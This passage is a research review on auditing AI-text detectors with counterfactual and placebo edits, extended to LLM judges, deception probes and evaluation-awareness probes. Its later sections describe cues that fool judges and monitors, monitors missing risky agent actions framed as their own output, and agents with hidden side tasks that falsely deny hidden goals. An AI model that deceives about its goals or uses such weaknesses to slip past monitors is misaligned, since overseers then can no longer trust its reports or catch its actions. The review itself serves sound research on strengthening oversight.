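Let T be the set of machine documents that the detector originally classifies correctly. The Artifact Reliance Score (ARS) is the share of them that the human layout turns into "human" verdicts:

ARS = (number in T called human after the human layout) / (number in T).

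The placebo score is the same share after the machine layout, and the net score is the difference between the two:

ARS_net = ARS − ARS_placebo.

Suppose a detector catches 200 of 500 machine abstracts. With the human layout, it labels 90 of those 200 as human, so ARS is 0.45. With the machine layout, it labels 10 of them as human, so the placebo score is 0.05. The net score is 0.40 because the human layout reversed 80 more of the 200 correct verdicts than the placebo did.

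The 200 abstracts may not be typical of the 500. If the detector relies on layout, it will tend to catch the abstracts with the most machine-like layout, which are also the ones that the human layout changes most. Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore prefer a second measure, which uses all the machine documents. It is the average fall in the machine score s under the counterfactual, minus the fall under the placebo:

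Δ_net = mean[s(original) − s(human layout)] − mean[s(original) − s(machine layout)].

If the average score in the example is 0.42 for the originals, 0.20 with the human layout and 0.40 with the machine layout, then Δ_net = 0.22 − 0.02 = 0.20. This measure doesn't depend on a threshold.

### Results for three public detectors

Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested three public detectors that hadn't been trained on these benchmarks: a RoBERTa model trained to recognize ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI's detector for GPT-2, and RADAR, whose developers trained it against a paraphrasing model. The table shows the net share of correct verdicts reversed, followed by the net fall in average score. A negative number means the machine layout had more effect than the human one.

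| Collection | ChatGPT detector | GPT-2 detector | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024 arXiv | 45.3%; 0.200 | 34.3%; 0.137 | 17.7%; −0.006 |
| M4 arXiv | 57.9%; 0.267 | 23.0%; 0.121 | 5.4%; −0.019 |
| COLING-2025 arXiv | 42.3%; 0.207 | 34.7%; 0.138 | 11.5%; 0.013 |
| IDMGSP introductions | −33.9%; −0.171 | −0.5%; −0.005 | 3.5%; 0.046 |
| CHEAT abstracts | −1.6%; −0.010 | 0.4%; 0.000 | 0.0%; 0.001 |

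On the arXiv abstracts, the ChatGPT detector relied most on layout. Using the human layout reversed 42% to 58% of its correct verdicts, beyond those reversed by the placebo. The 20–27% given in the paper's abstract as a share of decisions is actually the fall in average score. Before any edit, the three detectors caught only 23% to 51% of the machine abstracts.

The IDMGSP collection provides a useful check because its layout cue is reversed, with line breaks in 24% of the machine introductions and none of the human ones. The human layout flipped 7.9% of the ChatGPT detector's correct verdicts, but the machine layout flipped 41.8%, so the net score was negative. Selecting documents that the detector already caught could have exaggerated a positive effect, but it couldn't have changed the sign. In both kinds of collection, adding line breaks made the ChatGPT detector more likely to label text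 "human". On IDMGSP, neither layout had much effect on the GPT-2 detector, so this check supports the diagnosis for only one of the two detectors that relied on layout elsewhere. CHEAT's human and machine abstracts have nearly the same formatting, and layout had little effect on any detector there.

The placebo edit is an imperfect control because machine documents already have roughly the machine layout, so applying it changes them less than applying the human layout does. A detector that was merely unstable under large formatting changes would therefore get a positive net score. This may explain RADAR's results on the arXiv abstracts, where a net 5% to 18% of correct verdicts reversed but the average score barely moved. A better placebo would make an equally large change to formatting that doesn't differ between human and machine documents.

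Giving correctly classified human documents the machine layout reversed at most 2% of verdicts. Line breaks counted as evidence of a human author, but their absence didn't count as evidence of a machine. An audit that edited only the human documents would have missed this reliance on layout.

Across the ten collections, the score of the 27-feature regression predicted the ChatGPT detector's net ARS well (rank correlation 0.94). The regression takes little compute, so developers could run it before releasing a benchmark. The score didn't predict how much accuracy detectors would lose on other benchmarks, but ten partly related collections are too few for a firm conclusion.

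### Removing the formatting before training

If a detector has learned to depend on layout, training it on text with uniform formatting should make it work better on other collections. Voznyuk and Grabovoy fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa on each collection and tested them on the other nine, excluding near-duplicates of the training documents. The table shows the average macro-F1.

| Detector | Training text | Same collection | Other collections | Gap |
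|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Original | 0.981 | 0.662 | 0.320 |
| RoBERTa | Uniform formatting | 0.907 | 0.692 | 0.216 |
| DeBERTa | Original | 0.878 | 0.649 | 0.229 |
| DeBERTa | Uniform formatting | 0.878 | 0.651 | 0.227 |

The gap between RoBERTa's score on the training collection and its average score on other collections shrank by a third, mostly because the training-collection score fell. The average on other collections rose by only 0.030.

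As the diagnosis implied, the improvement was much larger for detectors that could have learned the artifact. RoBERTa trained on the original arXiv abstracts scored 0.333 on each of the four benchmarks without this artifact. A detector gets that score by giving every document the same label, since one class then has an F1 of 0.667 and the other has 0. After training on uniformly formatted abstracts, RoBERTa averaged 0.652. Detectors trained on collections without the artifact barely changed, and neither did DeBERTa, whose input didn't include the line breaks. Few of the reward-model repairs were supported by such specific evidence.

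Reweighting the training examples to remove the cue worked worse. Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave less weight to documents that the surface regression classified confidently. The regression classified nearly all of the arXiv abstracts confidently, so the detector had almost nothing left to learn from.

### Features that matter on one dataset and not another

Most of the cues that detectors are suspected of using are harder to edit than formatting. Many studies therefore use feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the features that went into it. The usual method, SHAP, starts from an average prediction and adds the document's features one at a time. A feature's contribution is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, across every possible order.

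A feature's attribution doesn't predict how the score would change if the feature changed. Suppose a detector gives a score of 1 to a document with a single paragraph and repetitive wording, and 0 to any document that lacks either. With a baseline score of 0, SHAP credits each feature with 0.5. Subtracting the single paragraph's contribution leaves a score of 0.5, but splitting the document into paragraphs would lower the score to 0. The interface that Marchenko Breneur and colleagues built lets users subtract contributions and warns them that the result isn't a counterfactual prediction.

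*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) used SHAP to compare stylometric detectors trained on two benchmarks. On PAN CLEF, which contains essays, news and fiction, the most important feature was the variety of parts of speech. On COLING-2025, which covers a wider range of material, it was the number of paragraphs, followed by how well the text compressed. Pudasaini and colleagues call the number of paragraphs a formatting artefact. In the COLING test data, the median was 1 paragraph for machine texts the detector correctly flagged and 17 for human texts it correctly cleared. Human texts it wrongly flagged also had a median of 1, so a lack of paragraph breaks may have contributed to these errors.

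They conclude that detectors learn the style of a dataset instead of signs of machine authorship. The difference in which features were important supports this, but the accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look. One detector's F1 score fell from 0.969 on PAN CLEF to 0.672 on COLING. Flagging every text as machine-written would have scored 0.77 on the 10,000 COLING documents they analysed. The best detector trained on COLING scored 0.80 there and wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts, so it hadn't learned to recognize human writing well even on its own benchmark.

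Their measure of part-of-speech variety also seems to differ between the datasets. They define it as an entropy, which can't exceed about 5.6 bits with 50 tags, but the published averages are about 2.3 for PAN CLEF and 12.0 for COLING. If they calculated it differently for the two datasets, that alone could make a detector trained on one fail on the other.

El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) found a more stable signal in a larger comparison, *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*. They trained linear classifiers on 284 features, using text from 30 language models and ten domains. Most features helped only in some settings. Measures of lexical richness, such as the proportion of distinct words in a text, were the only group whose removal consistently hurt performance on unseen model families. On new domains and models, the linear classifier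 had a macro-F1 of 0.811, compared with 0.703 for a fine-tuned neural detector that had done better on familiar material. But El Attar and colleagues retrained the classifier after removing each group, so their results show how useful lexical richness is in the data, not whether a particular detector relies on it.

Removing formatting and stock phrases doesn't leave detectors with a single signal that works everywhere. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, removed lists, headings, web addresses and phrases such as "Certainly!" from their data before training detectors. The detectors were still nearly perfect on the kind of text they had trained on and much worse on other kinds. For each of 80 linguistic features, the team measured how much the difference between human and machine text changed from training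 to testing, then correlated this change with accuracy. The correlation was strong for some features, such as use of the passive voice, in some set-ups, but no feature had a strong correlation in all of them. These correlations only suggest cues that detectors may rely on, and those cues still need to be tested.

### Reading the features inside a detector

Counting features limits a study to those someone defined in advance, but sparse autoencoders can find others in a network's activations. In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) applied them to Gemma-2-2b, a general language model, and trained a classifier on the resulting features to separate human from machine text. They examined the most important features by reading the texts that activated each one most strongly, and by strengthening it while Gemma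 was writing to see how the text changed.

Several features helped detect AI text across many domains. Kuznetsov and colleagues interpret them as excessive complexity, assertive claims, wordy introductions, repetition and formality. Other features were specific to a domain, such as speculative links on Reddit or excessive detail in finance. Two of the general features did worse than chance on text from older models such as Flan.

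These names are uncertain, since Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features, links the "excessive complexity" feature to mathematical expressions and the "assertive claims" feature to keywords about diabetes. The study is also better evidence about how language models write than about any existing detector. Gemma-2-2b wasn't trained to detect machine text, and strengthening a feature changes what Gemma writes rather than a detector's verdict.

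Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied something closer to a real detector. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2b to detect machine text, then trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. Another language model described each feature and used the description to predict how strongly various documents would activate it. They kept the features whose descriptions gave accurate predictions and trained a simple linear classifier on them. On familiar data, the classifier's F1 was 0.968, compared with 0.980 for the original detector.

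Many of the most important features for peer reviews of research papers were very specific. One responded to double colons after bold headings, which occurred in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. Others responded to the words "potential" and "thorough". Features that pointed towards a human author included sentences starting with "I" and the word "seems" used to give an opinion.

To check the importance scores, Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite documents to remove one described feature at a time. If the descriptions and scores were right, removing an important feature should change the verdict more than removing an unimportant one. For the linear classifier built on the fine-tuned detector, the rank correlation between importance and effect on the verdict was 0.80 on peer reviews and 0.62 on a more varied dataset. On the varied data, the rewrites shifted the targeted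 feature by 0.63 on average and the others by 0.27, so side effects may account for some of the change in verdict. The study had no placebo rewrite to measure them.

The descriptions can also be too broad. If a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and the dataset never contains "Tom" anywhere else, a description that mentions only "Tom" will pass the prediction test. In an informal check, about half of the descriptions were too broad in this way. Even perfect descriptions would explain only the linear classifier, which could reach nearly the same verdicts as the original detector for different reasons.

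### Why a stylistic signal isn't a shortcut like a line break

A detector is meant to judge who wrote a text, and without outside information it can use only the text itself. Some features of a text come from how its author writes. Language models, for example, overuse certain words because of how they were trained, so those words are evidence of authorship. But the line breaks in the arXiv abstracts came from the file that someone copied. Copying the machine abstracts the same way would have given them line breaks too, without changing who wrote them.

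People can use style to identify machine-written text very accurately. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paired human articles with machine articles on the same subject and of similar length. Five people who often used language models for writing judged 300 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong only once. They most often mentioned words such as "vibrant" and "crucial", followed by formulaic structures and a lack of originality. They may also have used cues they did not report.

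A stylistic signal can still fail when a different model writes the text. One of the five concentrated on typical AI vocabulary and did worse on articles by Claude, a model that person hadn't used. Another relied too much on informality and caught only 16.7% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer model. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) suggests that some detectors partly rely on style that models acquire during alignment training, the stage that teaches them to behave as assistants. If so, the signal is real for current assistants but could disappear if models were trained differently.

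A formatting cue isn't necessarily a shortcut. Dugan and colleagues argue that there is a good case for using a formatting quirk if machine text has it consistently across contexts. The double colons could be a habit of GPT-4o's, or they could come from the prompt used to generate the reviews. Asking GPT-4o for reviews in several different ways would help to tell which.

### When a real signal reverses

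Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* that a signal of AI text in one setting can indicate human text in another. They trained three language models to imitate authors such as Jane Austen and Mark Twain, and tested seven detectors that need no labelled examples. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.990 on ChatGPT's text from a general benchmark, but 0.087 on literary imitations by the model Qwen3-4B, which means it usually rated the real author's text as more machine-like than the imitation.

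The detectors assume that human text is more varied. Gao and colleagues measured variety as the number of dimensions needed to describe the text's word representations:

| | Human text | Machine text |
|---|---|---|
| General writing | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Literary writing | 12.0 | 13.1 |

A detector that treats low variety as a sign of a machine will rank the first pair correctly and the second pair wrongly.

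To find what had reversed, they used an optimized direction in the activations of GPT-2. For each domain, they took the difference between machine and human activations, v_G for general text and v_S for literary text. They then looked for a direction w of length 1 that minimizes

Σ (w · v_G)(w · v_S).

A negative product means that machine text lies on one side of human text in one domain and on the opposite side in the other. The answer is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric matrix

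A = ½ Σ (v_G v_Sᵀ + v_S v_Gᵀ).

An optimizer searching a large space for a reversal will probably find one, so the direction needed a separate test. Gao and colleagues shuffled the tokens of many texts to remove their meaning, sorted the results by their position along w, and tested whether the detectors could tell the two ends apart. Six detectors had an average AUROC above 0.6. The seventh, which measures entropy, was below 0.4, and it also behaves in the opposite way on ordinary text. AUROC stayed between 0.4 and 0.6 along a perpendicular direction and near 0.5 for random groups. This shows that the detectors respond to something that varies along w, but shuffled tokens differ greatly from the documents they normally receive.

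The reversal is better established than its cause. The literary imitations came from base models, which haven't had alignment training, so imitation wasn't the only difference from ChatGPT's text. When larger assistants imitated bloggers from a few examples, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC stayed between 0.576 and 0.995, so its scores didn't reverse. Memorization may matter too. Reversals were particularly strong for Austen, whose novels probably appear many times in language models' training data, which would make her sentences unusually predictable. Using average log-probability to separate her text from Qwen3-4B's imitations gave an AUROC of only 0.017.

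Trained classifiers instead transferred poorly between kinds of text. A RoBERTa detector trained on the general benchmark had an AUROC of 0.999 on that benchmark but 0.533, near chance, on the literary texts. Training on literary text raised the second figure to almost 1, but the detector still did poorly on blogs.

Different detectors may also treat the same feature as evidence for opposite verdicts. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) reports that some language models used as detectors cite clear, logical organization as a sign of a thoughtful human, while others cite it as a sign of formulaic machine writing. These are the detectors' stated reasons, and testing whether organization affects their verdicts would require editing the organization of the texts.

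### What optimized rewriting could add

Some cues are hard to isolate with hand-designed edits. In the CHEAT abstracts, for example, the strongest surface difference was average word length, which no edit can change while keeping every word. A search over rewrites could explore such cues, as well as combinations of cues that nobody had suspected.

Keeping the rewrites that the search rejects could make the results interpretable. An auditor could have a language model produce twenty rewrites of each document, discard any that change the meaning, and compare those that moved the detector's score most with those that hardly moved it. Because the same model wrote both groups under the same instructions, the rewrites that hardly moved the score would serve as a control group. If the successful rewrites repeatedly had shorter words, word length would become a candidate cue, which the auditor would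 then test with controlled edits on new documents, as Ravuru and Srivastava did for sentence pairs. The comparison would miss any cue that the rewriting model put into every version.

The most useful starting points for the search may be human texts that the detector wrongly flags as AI-written, since a small change that flips the verdict suggests what caused the error. The search would have to change only a few words or use alternatives written by people, because the correct verdict becomes unclear once a language model has heavily rewritten a text.

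A rewrite that gets past a detector is evidence about the detector it was optimized against, not about machine writing in general. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) reports that text altered to get past one detector can keep stylistic traces that another detector recognizes.

Researchers already use optimized counterfactuals to explain detectors of AI-generated images. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026) searches for a small, plausible change that reverses the detector's verdict, concentrating the change in regions that an explanation map marks as important. Restricting text rewrites in the same way would keep them short and easy to read, but the search could not find a cue that the map had missed. An auditor could run the search with and without the restriction and examine any successful changes outside the marked passages.

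## Do these tests work on judges and probes that watch AI systems?

An auditor of an AI-text detector usually knows who wrote each document, so a wrong verdict is easy to recognize. With LLM judges and probes, people may disagree about which of two answers the judge should prefer, or whether a statement the probe flags is a lie. The auditor can still change one cue and see whether the verdict changes, but it is harder to tell whether the verdict should have changed. Studies of judges and probes have mostly tested cues already named, rather than using an optimizer to find new ones.

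### What current LLM judges respond to

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested two LLM judges from 2024 and five from 2026 on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Each test changed one thing, such as the order of the answers or the tone of one of them. Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers also sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the rate at which the verdict changed between the two. For example, swapping the answers changed 15% of Claude Haiku 5.5's verdicts, but repeating the same prompt changed 9%, leaving an excess of 6 percentage points.

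This subtraction slightly understates a cue's effect. If a cue changes 20% of verdicts and chance independently changes 10%, then 2% change twice and end up where they started. That leaves 26% of verdicts changed, and subtracting the 10% due to chance gives 16 points instead of 20.

The table shows the excess for some of the cues, in verdicts per hundred.

| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
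|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Padding added to the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padding added to the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Invented citation added to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Either answer rewritten in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Neutral note about one assistant | 4 | 4 | −1 to 2 |

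Position bias, the best-known fault of earlier judges, has almost disappeared. Length still matters, but the 2026 judges score padded answers lower, so padding changes their verdicts mainly when it is in the better answer. Lukassen and colleagues adapted a benchmark that had padded only the worse answer. In its original form, it would have made these judges look unaffected by length.

The neutral note, which calls one assistant a software engineer, is a placebo edit. Notes that gave the assistant an identity such as "refugee" changed about as few verdicts as the neutral note did, so there is no sign that the 2026 judges responded to the identities themselves.

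The tone test has no such control. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the answers, and one angry version asks the user, "Do I have to spell it out for you?" The original answers differed mainly in clarity and coherence, which an emotional rewrite can also damage. Some rewrites flipped almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, so the effect may depend on what else each rewrite changed. Lukassen and colleagues say that only human judgements of the same items could settle this. The citation test is open to a similar doubt, because a judge may be right to distrust an implausible source.

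They also tested eight typed decision models, most of which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option instead of text. Two are built on Qwen3.8-27B, one of the 2026 judges. The claim about what most people prefer changed 6 in 100 of Qwen's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 26 and 27 in 100 for the two models built on it. An audit of a language model therefore may not apply to a judge built on that model.

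The probabilities also show effects too small to flip a verdict. Repeating a prompt moved the median decision model's probability by only 0.003. Changes in position, tone, citations and claimed popularity each moved it by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts without flipping the verdict.

The effect of authorship is harder to test by changing a label. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied language models that check the actions of AI agents. These monitors were more likely to miss risky or incorrect actions when the actions appeared in the conversation as their own earlier output than when a user presented them. Stating that the same model had produced the action did not cause this by itself, so an audit that changed only an authorship label would have missed the problem.

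### Whether a judge's reasons match the cues

Judges often explain their verdicts, which would make auditing easier if the explanations were reliable. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached opposite labels to two answers, such as "written in 1950" and "written in 2025", then swapped the labels. They tested six judges, all now fairly old, on 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories. For each label, they measured how much the swap changed the rate at which the judge chose the first answer, and how many of its written reasons mentioned the label.

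On factual questions, swapping the dates moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards the newer label, but none of its reasons mentioned the date. On stories, Claude 3 Haiku's choices moved by 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the date either. Qwen3-235B's choices moved by 32 points on factual questions, and 57% of its reasons mentioned the date. On stories, its choices moved by 29 points, but only 5% of its reasons mentioned the date.

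A label may also appear in a judge's stated reasons but have little effect on its choices. The author's ethnicity came up in 46% of Qwen3-235B's reasons on factual questions, but swapping the labels moved its choices by only 3 points. The 3-point change is a net figure, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

Requiring the verdict before the reason may have made the reasons worse, because the judges were justifying a choice they had already written down. Lukassen and colleagues asked for the explanation first. In one published answer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gives the right verdict and explains that a claimed majority doesn't change its assessment. Across the whole test, though, such claims changed 6 in 100 of its verdicts beyond chance.

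*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) therefore proposes testing whether both the verdict and the explanation stay the same when an irrelevant cue changes.

### What deception probes learn from their training instructions

A common way to train a deception probe is to show a language model the same factual statement after two different instructions, one to pretend to be honest and one to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. Its training label is therefore "the instruction was deceptive", not "the model lied". Jayabahu works out how often these labels agree in the game with a rival, when both instructions are equally common:

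agreement = ½ [(1 − h) + d],

where h is the rate at which the model lies under the honest instruction and d the rate under the deceptive one. If h is 5% and d is 95%, the labels agree 95% of the time, and a probe that detects only the instruction will look like a good lie detector.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying four parts of the set-up. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each factor varied, and the team tried only three layers on Gemma.

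Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular facts. But we would expect the same result if each probe learned whatever distinguished the two instructions it was trained on. The probe trained on the standard pair flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model instructed to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. The researchers suggest that this probe may classify telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

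On one set of questions that gave models an incentive to contradict known facts, the standard probe's AUROC was 0.374, worse than chance. Replacing its standard pair of instructions with a pair about lying under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697. Across ten datasets, the standard pair averaged 0.689, and one pair chosen in advance averaged 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797, which is an optimistic estimate of what an auditor could achieve.

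*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly for confounds. The team had models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The true answers followed one system prompt and the false answers another, so a probe could separate them by recognizing the prompt. The team then placed both answers after the character's prompt, which removed that cue.

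Another of their tests separated truth from obedience to instructions. For example, a user asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, and the false one, "[11]", follows it. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the earlier probes and a new one.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | True answer breaks the instruction |
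|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false facts, including cases where the instruction demands a false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the last test, the four earlier probes usually ranked the obedient falsehood as more truthful than the disobedient truth. The new probe's perfect score there is unsurprising, because its training data separated truth from obedience. Its success with the character prompts is better evidence that removing this confound helped. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' confound tests, but had an AUROC of only 0.171 when both answers followed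 the character's prompt.

### Results for more expressive probes

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of sources. They used equal numbers of honest and dishonest examples and controlled for length and number of messages. Some of the probes combine information from many tokens and several layers. They tested the probes on agents that had a hidden side task in addition to the user's request. On two collections of such tasks, the best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% and 98.0%, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the strongest language-model monitors that saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning.

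Performance was still improving when Hollinsworth and colleagues used all their training data. Natarajan and colleagues found that the training facts hardly mattered, but they varied only the topics of short statements. The two findings are compatible because Hollinsworth and colleagues also varied the kind of conversation and the reason for lying.

The comparison included the agents' steps before they began the side task, when they already had the hidden instruction, so a probe couldn't have succeeded by detecting the instruction alone. But the agents pursued the side task because they were told to, so the result doesn't show how the probes would respond to misbehaviour that nobody requested.

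In another test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was false for one and true for the other. A probe separated the denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. It couldn't have relied on the visible text, but the two models had different fine-tuning, so it might have used another difference between them. The team also asked individual models about goals they did and didn't have, which avoids that problem. The probe's AUROC was then above 90% for five of eight models. The models' own probability of admitting the lie when asked worked about as well, with a median of 91.3% compared with 90.8% for the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may still be a problem in real use.

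### Does an evaluation-awareness probe detect tests or their format?

An evaluation-awareness probe is meant to detect whether a model's activations distinguish a test from ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared such probes with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. Those comparisons don't rule out that the probes rely on other features of format, since benchmark questions are often multiple-choice and real users usually write freely.

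Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated whether a prompt is a test from whether it is formatted like one, using probes on Llama-3.1-8B. A language model rewrote real users' requests as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark served as informal test prompts. The table shows how many prompts each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Trained on benchmark questions and user chats | Trained on all four kinds |
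|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Informal test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Rewriting the user requests in an academic tone without the benchmark format, a placebo edit, had almost no effect on the first probe. This suggests that the probe responds to the layout of a benchmark question rather than to formal language. At first, some rewrites unintentionally included an answer. After Devbunova removed these, the share that the probe classified as tests rose from 55–70% to 94–95%.

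Training on all four kinds broke the link with format, but the second probe may still not detect evaluation. Its training and test prompts came from the same four sources, so it may have learned to recognize the sources instead. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) adopts controls for such artifacts.

Results on new material are less encouraging. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether probes could predict when a model would produce a particular marker. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Another probe reached 0.931 on one benchmark but scored below chance on ordinary chats.

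### When there is no agreed label

An auditor can show that an overseer relies on a cue without knowing the right verdict, but must know the right verdict to call the cue spurious. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a deliberate attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

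One of their examples comes from an honesty benchmark. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro says everything is secure, but also describes the agent's rigid posture and rush of adrenaline, as if writing a story. The benchmark would count this as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believes it is in this situation, so a probe that didn't flag the answer might be right.

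A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think Gemini may have come to believe it was Qwen, rather than lying about it.

The newer probes rely on conflicting definitions of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer the model gives while playing a flat-earther as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Hollinsworth and colleagues judge an answer by what the model believes in the current context. They trained a model to promote a fictional company to business customers and to behave normally with free users. Their probe rarely flagged the model when it told free users that it had no such goal, and they suggest that the model may believe this in that setting. To decide whether the denial is a lie under von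 Klinski and colleagues' definition, someone would first have to establish what the model says by default.

LLM judges raise the same difficulty. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested safety judges by adding apologies to answers, because models often apologize when they refuse unsafe requests. An apology doesn't make dangerous instructions safe, so a judge that changes its verdict on them because of one is clearly using a shortcut. But an apology could be a legitimate reason to prefer an answer if the judge is rating helpfulness or politeness.

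An auditor could therefore start with cases on which the competing definitions agree. For example, "7 + 6 = 11" is false under any definition, so a falsehood probe that consistently favours 11 because that answer has the right brackets is wrong.

### Publishing a cue

Publishing a cue that an overseer relies on helps developers fix the overseer, but it also helps other people exploit it. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that detailed research on detecting deception could similarly help someone train models whose deception is harder to detect. They also warn that effective detectors may create false confidence.

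Whether publishing a bias does more good than harm depends partly on the bias's direction. If a judge rewards a cue, anyone who wants a better score can add it. If it wrongly punishes one, as the 2026 judges may do with emotional language, publication also helps honest writers who would otherwise lose marks. How quickly the developer can repair the overseer matters too, because attackers can use the finding until the old version is replaced.

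An auditor could tell the developer first, then publish the type of cue, its effect size and the controls, but withhold the exact wording until the flaw is fixed. Other researchers would find the result harder to check until then. Lukassen, von Klinski, Hollinsworth and their colleagues all released data, which lets others repeat their tests and look for missed confounds.

Public tests can also become less useful if models train on them. Lukassen and colleagues note that the models they tested may have seen some of the benchmark's items during training. A later judge that does well on the same items may have learned those examples without losing the underlying bias. Auditors can keep some items private to check whether a repair works on cases the developer hasn't seen.
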